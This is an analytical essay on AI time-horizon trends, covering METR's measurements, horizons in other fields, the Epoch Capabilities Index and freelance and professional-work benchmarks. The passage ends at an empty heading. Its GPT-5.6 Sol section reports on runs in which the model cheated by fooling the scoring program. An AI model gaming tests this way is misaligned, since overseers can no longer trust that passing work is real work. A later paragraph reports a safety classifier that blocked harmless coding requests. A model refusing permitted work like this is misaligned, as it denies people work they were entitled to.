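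The 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate until early 2025. During 2025, the 50% horizon on the original suite grew fivefold, from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon less than doubled.

When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, against 20 for the previous best models. A commenter took this as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress whose accelerating curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter was right about 2025, since Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes at the end of the year. Within a few months, however, Mythos Preview reached or came close to four hours. Part of that increase came from changes METR made to its task suite in between and from the March correction, which generally lengthened 80%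 horizons, but these changes are unlikely to account for a six- to ninefold rise.

### Doubling times and their starting dates

METR's January results give three different growth rates, depending on which models the trend includes:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (over 6 months) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (over 4 months) | 6.9 times |
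| Since 2024 | 89 days (about 3 months) | 17 times |

People usually round the first of these doubling times to seven months. Later estimates are near four months, which means eightfold growth in a year. Newsroom America attributes the four-month figure to METR's original plot, but that plot showed about seven months.

Two years of growth multiplies the horizon by 13 at the slowest of these rates and by nearly 300 at the fastest.

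The trend since 2024 is so steep partly because it starts just after a lull. Comparing pairs of models from METR's series shows this:

| From | To | Number of doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 6.7 | 7 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.5 | 27 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.6 | Under 3 months |
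| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 | Under 4 months |

Each row depends on only two models, so the figures are rough. But GPT-4o was barely ahead of GPT-4 after 14 months, and a trend that starts in 2024 includes the catch-up growth but not the slow period before it.

The third row may also overstate the pace of growth because difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. GPT-4o's horizon was within that range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was beyond it, so about 2.6 of the 3.6 doublings between them should have needed relatively little new ability. The fourth row lies entirely above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises more evenly. Its doubling time is still under four months, so the 2-to-30-minute range can't explain all of the faster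 growth. About four months therefore seems a better estimate of the recent doubling time than 89 days.

The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A laboratory that spends 1% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning can multiply that spending by ten with little effect on its total budget, but one that already spends 50% would need a much larger budget to do the same. The explanation is plausible, though it assumes that reinforcement learning caused most of the speed-up.

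Claude Opus 4.6 had a much longer horizon than the slower, long-run trend predicted. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and its author guessed 24, with an 80% chance of more than 15. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours, compared with about 7 hours on the long-run trend and between 9 and 10 on the 89-day trend.

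It is also easy to read too much into one new model. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, compared GPT-5.2 (394 minutes) with Opus 4.6 (870 minutes), which was released 56 days later. He calculated a doubling time of 49 days and concluded that growth was accelerating and that Anthropic had probably made a specific breakthrough in keeping agents working alone. Both figures predate the March correction. Changing Opus 4.6 to 12 hours and leaving GPT-5.2 as it was gives a doubling time of 64 days. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 already extended past 12 hours, so the apparent jump could be partly noise.

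### How far errors in human times could change the trend

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much these results depend on the human completion times. Its estimates of horizons and doubling times account for uncertainty in the human times, including uncertainty from failed attempts and from tasks that nobody completed. METR's own intervals leave this uncertainty out.

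Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

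The last of these errors could mean that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 2 hours 20 minutes or more than 12 hours, rather than the measured 5 hours 20 minutes. It would not affect the growth rate, because multiplying every task length by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have used stronger baseliners on harder tasks, which can't be tested with the public data. Those people would finish sooner than a typical professional, so the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short, the horizons of recent models would be too low, and true growth would be faster than METR reports. Witkin suggests that specialists could do the long tasks much faster than METR's baseliners, which would mean that true growth is slower than METR reports.

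The long-run trend holds even under a deliberately harsh correction. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was only the 7 hours or so that METR found on its private tasks, and long tasks actually take a third of their recorded time, the corrected horizon would be about 2 hours 20 minutes. That is still 12 doublings above GPT-2's 2 seconds, or one doubling every seven months.

With this error, the recent acceleration disappears. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stayed at one hour, the doubling time over the following year would be about nine months, although the same error would probably lower that model's horizon somewhat too.

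### How the suite saturated

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite take people 16 hours or more. When METR released the suite, the newest models could already do all but relatively few of the tasks. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) said the METR chart might soon be obsolete. METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

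METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's 50% horizon to estimate it. Passes on the shorter tasks set a lower limit, and failures on the longer ones set an upper limit. When a model passes most of the longest tasks available, the lower limit is still well supported, but there is very little evidence for the upper one. This is why the figure for Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours".

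There is little evidence at the top of the task range, as a calculation with the five longest tasks shows. A model that passes two of them has a 40% success rate on that group, and a model that passes three has a 60% success rate. On a curve with the slope of Claude Opus 4.5's, going from 40% to 60% would quadruple the horizon. The real fit also uses the other 223 tasks, which reduces the effect of a single pass, but those tasks provide less and less information about where a very strong model begins to fail.

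Claude Opus 4.6 was already close enough to this ceiling for its horizon to depend heavily on the analysis. METR first put it at about 14.5 hours, and the March correction reduced that to 12. Excluding failures on the easiest tasks gave 9 hours, and excluding the public tasks gave just over 7. METR didn't run the model again for any of these changes. The highest figure is about twice the lowest, a difference equal to four months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

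METR's suite has many tasks longer than 3 to 4 hours, so METR can still place an 80% horizon of that length between tasks a model completes and tasks it fails. Failures on very short tasks strongly affect the 80% horizon, but in 2026 it is better than the 50% horizon for comparing the strongest models.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the meaning of success

METR estimates 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR's third estimate, 71 hours, presumably excludes those runs.

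Even a few such runs can move a horizon a long way. Suppose an agent attempts 16-hour tasks ten times, with four honest successes, four honest failures and two runs in which it cheats. With Opus 4.5's slope again, the results would be:

| Treatment of the two runs | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8 hours |
| Leave out | 4 of 8 (50%) | 16 hours |
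| Count as successes | 6 of 10 (60%) | 32 hours |

Each of these treatments can distort the time horizon. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent couldn't have done the task honestly, but sometimes it could have. Excluding the runs assumes that the agent would have succeeded in them as often as in its honest runs, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. If cheating counts as success, the horizon measures the length of the tasks on which the agent can pass the scoring program, honestly or not, and a flaw in that program may be as easy to exploit on a 20-hour task as on a 20-minute one.

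The lowest figure is the most useful for deciding what to delegate, because a client who asks for a faster program and gets one that only fools the speed test hasn't received what they asked for. But runs that fool the test are more than ordinary failures to someone worried about what the system might do unsupervised, because they show that the system has a skill the task wasn't designed to measure and will use it.

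The trend after February 2026 also depends on which figure is used for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the lowest, the model is slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6 and the best horizon hasn't grown since Mythos Preview, while with the highest, the horizon has grown more than twentyfold since Opus 4.6. The two larger figures are far longer than the longest task in the suite, which takes a person 30 hours, so they are extrapolations to lengths METR hasn't tested. The older suite can no longer show whether growth on software tasks has sped up, slowed or kept its pace since the spring of 2026.

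### The November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR replaced its old plot with one based on a broader set of tasks. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the earlier suite, and others are more open-ended. For the strongest models, the new plot supersedes the earlier figures, which had reached the limit of what the earlier suite could measure. Kinniment and colleagues' title describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

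Longer tasks allow METR to measure longer time horizons, but the lengths of those tasks are harder to establish. A task of one working month takes about 160 hours, so one attempt would cost $8,000 to $16,000 before any bonus, at the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its earlier baseliners. METR already relied on estimates for most of the longest tasks in its January suite. If the estimates for long tasks were all four times too high, a model would appear two doublings further ahead than it really was, which is about eight months of progress at the recent pace.

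The open-ended tasks test judgement in work related to AI research. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, the evaluation-design task, METR's staff found none of the models' work useful. But according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR rates the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

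These two results on evaluation design are compatible if a design can meet METR's standard without being good enough for its staff to use. They also suggest that progress isn't confined to work a program can score, since models improved noticeably in a year at something that required human judges. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work and said much more research is needed.

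The ratings only rank designs, so a move from clearly below a bar to borderline above it can't be converted into a doubling time. They also don't show whether the next improvement will be as large as the last, or how many more improvements are needed before METR would use a model's evaluation instead of one by its own staff. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

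## Time horizons outside software

METR's task suite is mostly software work, so growing time horizons on it can't by themselves show that AI is becoming more capable in general. If the time horizon reflects a general ability, horizons in mathematics, driving and office work should be growing too.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses nine existing benchmarks with public scores for many leading systems and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people.

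### Estimating horizons from published scores

In METR's own suite, most task lengths come from timed professionals. For the other fields, METR had to use rougher sources:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of human times |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | Average of two experts' time estimates |
| Mock AIME | Hard school-level competition mathematics | A guess at how test-takers should divide 180 minutes among 15 questions |
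| MATH | Competition mathematics | One METR researcher, who timed himself on 28 questions |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | The same researcher's rule of thumb of 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium or hard problems |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer from images of the screen | Length of human demonstrations, increased because people succeeded only 72% of the time |
| WebArena | Using websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
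| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance between driver takeovers, converted to time at assumed speeds |

Many leaderboards publish only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope of the success curve. In those cases METR assumed the average slope from its software suite, about 0.6, which means each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%. It then found the horizon that would produce the published score.

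The assumed slope matters most when a model's horizon is far from the length of the benchmark's tasks. If a model solves 80% of a set of 10-minute problems, its 50% horizon is about 50 minutes with a slope of 0.6, but about 104 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5's slope of 0.41. METR warns that any one benchmark's result is fairly noisy, and that many of these horizons fall outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark.

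### Mathematics, computer use and driving

Time horizons in mathematics, science questions and competitive programming were similar to those in software and grew at similar rates. The best models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. METR's software suite was in the middle of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months.

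On visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or roughly two minutes, but were growing at a similar rate. Poor mouse control may be part of the reason. OSWorld reports inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of 550 sampled failures, often after the agent had planned the right steps. METR notes that mouse control might not explain the results on WebArena, where agents could read a page's underlying structure.

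Driving improved much more slowly, with Tesla's horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR counted an hour without a driver takeover as success on an hour-long task, and assumed a constant risk of takeover, as in Ord's half-life model. Under that assumption, a car that averages 60 minutes between takeovers has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes (60 × ln 2).

The Tesla result is weak evidence that general AI systems improve slowly at physical tasks. It covers one company's driving software, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead. Drivers may also use the software mainly where they know it works, which would distort the measured time horizon.

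All of these figures describe systems from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show current levels. If computer-use horizons had kept doubling every four months since March 2025, a two-minute horizon would have passed an hour by November 2026.

The gap in 2025 may also have been smaller than a factor of 50 suggests. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's software tasks, difficulty for AI increases little between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If the same is true outside software, nearly four of the 5.6 doublings between 2 and 100 minutes require little new ability.

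A model may also appear to have a short horizon in some field partly because the only available benchmark has short tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Most of the horizons it calculated for individual benchmarks were within about a factor of ten of the model's overall horizon, but benchmarks with longer tasks tended to give longer horizons.

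### Fields where longer tasks aren't harder

A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. On Video-MME, a test of questions about videos, METR used video length as a stand-in for the time a person would need. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If this slow decline continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

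Video length is a poor guide to how difficult a question is, so the result does not show that the model could do 16 hours of work. A person can skip through a long video to find the answer, and a question about an hour of footage may need no more steps than one about a minute. The price of freelance software jobs, another possible stand-in for task length, also turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty.

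METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if task length had too little effect on success for most models. *Think Fast* also excluded benchmarks on which a model's score barely changed with task length. These exclusions are reasonable, since such benchmarks have no meaningful horizon, but they make the fields look more alike than they are because the comparison covers only fields where the measure works.

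Narrow systems can also have extremely long horizons. METR cites a suggestion that chess engines plausibly have horizons of years, because a person might need that long to find equally good moves. But a chess engine can't do tasks outside chess, such as booking a train ticket, so a long horizon in one field shows very little about general capability unless the same system also does well in other fields.

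### The UK institute's cyber horizons

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, calculates time horizons for cybersecurity. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest.

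It reports 80% horizons and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. This is fairly close to the 25 minutes METR found on software for GPT-5, released a month earlier.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raised the estimated annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Dropping any one model from the February analysis still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

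Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an exception or the start of faster growth. Like METR's suite, AISI's has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

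AISI calculates from METR's data that 80% horizons on software have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to the 4.7 months it found for cyber tasks. The two organisations used different tasks and different human timings, so this similarity makes it less likely that METR's trend is an accident of its task selection. It's much weaker evidence that the trend is general, because cybersecurity is closely related to software and METR's suite already includes some cybersecurity tasks.

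### Office work and robotics

Office work would be a better test of generality, but data on how long people take to do it is harder to get. GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), experts reported their own completion times and reviewers checked them. Nobody timed the experts as they worked, so a horizon calculated from these tasks would depend on how well they remembered or estimated the time they took.

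*BRIDGE* (2026) criticises METR's estimates for other fields on similar grounds, arguing that they rely on rules of thumb for each benchmark and become fragile when tasks are varied and open-ended. It proposes inferring human times from how hard tasks are for AI models, using tasks with known times for calibration. This could save a lot of money, but it can't show whether horizons work in a new field, because it assumes that difficulty for AI corresponds to human time there, which is what needs testing.

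In robotics, general-purpose models have recently caught up with specialised systems on many tests. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), by Grid Robotics, cites an early evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026. On many benchmarks, Astra outperformed controllers trained for specific robot tasks, without extra training for those tasks. This is better evidence of generality than the Tesla trend because the same model also writes software and answers questions. But the evaluation compares Astra with other robot systems, so it doesn't give a time horizon, and the studies differ in how much task knowledge they give the model and how many actions they allow it.

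Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for robots. Moving a cup to a table takes a person a few seconds. A robot has to find the cup, choose where to grip it and check along the way that it hasn't dropped the cup. Grid Robotics describes a case where the gripping software reports success although the cup is still on the shelf.

Its proposed scale for robots measures delegated scope instead of time. The four levels are a single action, a task, a workflow of several tasks, and a standing role, such as being responsible for a household's breakfast.

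### Equal growth or different growth

Horizons in two fields can differ because one field started behind, or because the two are growing at different rates. The difference matters a great deal over a few years. The table starts with the rough 2025 levels for software and computer use and adds an invented field that is level with software but grows at Tesla's rate:

| Field | Start | After 20 months | After 40 months |
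|---|---|---|---|
| Software, doubling every 4 months | 100 minutes | 53 hours | 1,700 hours |
| Computer use, doubling every 4 months | 2 minutes | 1 hour | 34 hours |
| Invented field, doubling every 20 months | 100 minutes | 3 h 20 min | 6 h 40 min |

Computer use starts with a time horizon one-fiftieth as long as software's, but after 40 months its horizon is the longer of the two shortest among the fields. It also stays a fixed time behind software. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at four months each. This matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

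If most fields follow this pattern, software horizons are an early indicator of general capability, and forecasters can adjust for each field's delay. This would also suggest that progress across fields has a shared cause, such as more computing power or better training methods.

If time horizons grow at different rates in different fields, the lag between software and the other fields will not stay constant. A system could reach 1,700 hours in software and still be unable to do a day's work in a field where growth is slower. General capability would then depend on the slower fields, and the software trend would be of little use for predicting when it will arrive. METR makes a related point about automation, which it expects to depend on the last skills that AI acquires.

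METR's results fit equal growth better, since time horizons for computer use grew about as fast as those for software and no field showed slower-than-exponential growth. But doubling times within its main group ranged from two to six months, which is the difference between 64-fold and fourfold growth in a year. Some of that spread is measurement error, but the data aren't good enough to show how much.

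The choice of benchmarks also favours fields where AI improves quickly. METR suggests that people may create benchmarks for fields where AI is about to improve. It adds that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely mostly on skills its benchmarks don't cover.

### How closely the horizon follows the Epoch index

Another way to look for a general ability is to compare the horizon with models' scores on many other tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark scores into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assume that a model's score depends on its capability C and on the benchmark's difficulty D:

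*score = σ(α × (C − D))*

Here σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare two models that have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

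They then fitted a line that predicts METR's horizon from C, using about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. Capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. With the horizon in minutes, their formula is

*horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)*

It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (C = 1.60) and about 3 hours for GPT-5 (C = 2.65). METR measured 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. For GPT-5, it first measured 2 hours 17 minutes and later 3 hours 34 minutes.

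The published index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those 20 points correspond to 0.84 units of C, and the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units, so a doubling takes about 4.5 points. Epoch AI rounds this to five and says the relationship appeared to hold when the index was launched. Epoch AI puts the index's growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At five points per doubling, horizons double about every 4.3 months, which is very close to the rate measured directly on software.

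Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* applies the rule of five points to the 80% horizon, while Epoch AI doesn't specify a success rate. The rate matters because METR's 50% horizon grew much faster than its 80% horizon during 2025, so five points can't have been right for both.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* tested the relationship on new models, using Anthropic's own version of the index to predict an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR measured 3 to 4 hours for an early version, so the prediction was too high by less than a factor of two, which is a good result for a model well beyond the earlier data. The post also predicted a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, but METR's tasks were too easy to test that.

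### What a common factor shows

The index can predict horizons because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank models in the same order. Much of this correlation may reflect newer models being better at everything, just as height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 3 to 16 because both increase with age. Epoch AI gives the same warning about METR's data, which run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5.

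In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) looked for common factors, which are hidden quantities that would explain why scores rise and fall together, in the results of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. Removing the effect of release date lowered this by 14.9 percentage points, to about 60%. Improvement in newer models therefore explains some of the common factor, but a large part remains among models of similar age.

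Four of the 12 benchmarks, including GDPval, represent paid or agentic work, but they did not form a separate factor. Still, three factors predicted scores on these benchmarks slightly better than one did, at least with the statistical methods that worked best. A single number therefore summarizes performance well but omits some information. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar result, with a smaller second factor that separated out models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. Most of these models were versions of Claude.

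*ADELE technical blog* lists analyses that found one, two or three factors, and attributes the disagreement to changes in the models tested and to benchmark collections that are too narrow.

Epoch AI describes two explanations for a dominant factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs its own work, but developers have the money and the customers to improve all of them at once. Scores look much the same in both worlds because skills improve together in either case. Epoch AI treats the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

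The two worlds differ most in fields that developers haven't worked on. In a deep world, a system with a long software horizon should also do well in those fields. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that isn't in the training data, but outsiders don't know what developers trained on.

A common factor doesn't show that fields grow at the same rate. Suppose software horizons double every 4 months and driving horizons every 20 months. If each new generation of models is better than the last at both, the models rank in the same order in both fields and the rank correlation is perfect, even though the gap between the fields widens 16-fold every 20 months. Correlation doesn't measure breadth either. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone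 has.

### A shared bias toward checkable tasks

The agreement between the index and the horizon would mean less if both were based mainly on tasks that AI improves at fastest. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real work in the same field because they are cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to use in reinforcement learning. Naam argues that the need for mechanical scoring favors clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work.

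Growth in both measures sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, and that growth in METR's horizon became 40% faster in October 2024. It links the change to models that reason before answering and to more reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning mostly improved performance on tasks with checkable answers, growth in both measures would have sped up even without faster progress on other work. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

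More benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't remove this bias. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. The paper presents this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

Zhu's results partly answer the objection. His data include GDPval as an Elo rating, which is based on comparing pieces of work with each other instead of counting correct answers. The work-related benchmarks as a group still correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. Models that do better on checkable tests therefore also tend to produce better office work. But an Elo rating only shows which model's work is preferred, so the best model could still be far from finishing the job without help.

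## Tests on paid projects, whole jobs and budgets

Some tests grade an agent's work by whether a client would accept it, whether an expert prefers it to a professional's version, or how much improvement it achieves within a given budget, rather than by task length in hours. Most of their tasks come from jobs that people were paid to do, so they should reflect what people can delegate better than a suite of software tasks does. But their results differ widely. In papers from October 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against professionals' work on one test and completed 1.7% of the projects on another.

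### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects, most of them past work by freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project has a brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). One brief is to redesign an engagement ring around a new stone, and another is to animate an advertisement for a tree-care company. The professionals reported a median time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200 per project, though some projects took over 100 hours.

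Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's. The project counts as automated if at least two of them judge that the agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

The judges agreed 94% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems because nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

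In the first results, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Judges found poor quality in 46% of all deliverables, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly sound effects, logos, reports and data charts.

The best result has since risen quickly:

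| Date | Best system | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November ranking comes from a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), which also relays the Center for AI Safety's claim that the rate doubles every three months. This matches the first and last rows, but it depends on a single model, Fable 5.2. Without it, the doubling time would be about four months. The runner-up in November, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra completed 20.8%. The rate also can't keep doubling for long, since two more doublings would take it past 100%.

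Some of the improvement came from the set-up. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the agents tested in July could use over 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project, with a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. The July results don't include runs of the same models in the older set-up, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from better models.

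Automated judging would make the test much cheaper, but it failed on the newer models. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until its acceptance rate for four older models matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%. The same judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.3%. One bathroom design shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture of the room made with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to see that the two don't match, and AI judges are still poor at using 3D software.

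### When neither hours nor price predicts success

On the Remote Labor Index, AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. The Center for AI Safety says models still cannot transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but can produce in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours.

The Remote Labor Index cannot produce a meaningful time horizon because success doesn't decline with project length. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if the odds of failure rise less than 1.28-fold with each doubling of task length, and the flat trend here is well below that threshold. The evidence is still thin, since Fable 5's 15.8% amounts to only 38 successful projects across all lengths. But someone choosing freelance work to delegate would probably learn more from the type of work than from how long it takes.

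SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, uses real freelance software jobs worth a total of $1 million, so its results can be counted in dollars earned. Price seems a plausible substitute for hours because clients usually pay more for bigger jobs, but METR found it a poor guide to which jobs models could do. One reason may be that prices reflect things besides difficulty, such as urgency. A shop whose checkout fails the day before a sale might pay a lot for a ten-minute repair.

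On the Remote Labor Index, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, or $1,720 of $143,991. Its six successful projects paid an average of $287, well below the average for all projects in the set. However, a few very expensive projects raise the overall average, and $287 is above the median price of $200. Six projects drawn at random could easily have paid as little.

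### Expert work from 44 occupations

GDPval, also from OpenAI, covers occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, which includes legal, financial, engineering and medical documents. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports human grades for a subset of 220 tasks with a median length of five hours.

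The graders worked in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. They saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as the expert's or better. Two equally good experts would each win about half of the comparisons that weren't ties, so this score is close to parity. The model's other deliverables were rated worse than the expert's, which doesn't mean they were unfinished.

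Win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily on longer ones, whereas success on the Remote Labor Index did not depend on task length. The mix of work may explain the difference, because a longer legal memo requires more of the same skills, while a longer freelance project may be in a different field.

A win rate can also show how much time delegation saves. Suppose an expert gives the task to a model, reviews the result, and redoes the whole task if the result isn't good enough:

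*expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time*

In Patwardhan and colleagues' data, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If the expert redoes the other 61% of tasks, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the expert, but delegating to it would cut the expected time by only 11%.

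With these figures, delegation starts to save time at a win rate of about 28%. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so using it would have made the work take 15% longer. The calculation underestimates the savings by assuming that the expert always starts again from nothing, since most people would correct a decent draft. But it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. Other experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. That is about one in every 50 or 60 of all its deliverables, which could cancel the savings in a field like medicine.

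APEX-Agents, a more recent test from the company Mercor, covers professional services such as law and consulting. Results from a related software test, APEX-SWE, show that what people can delegate depends on the product as well as the model. When Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5, it added a new safety classifier that blocks some requests and sends them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mercor found that the model's score on APEX-SWE then fell by about ten percentage points, to 54.8%, because the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests. Its results on professional-services tasks hardly changed.

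### How GPT-5 could score 39% and 1.7%

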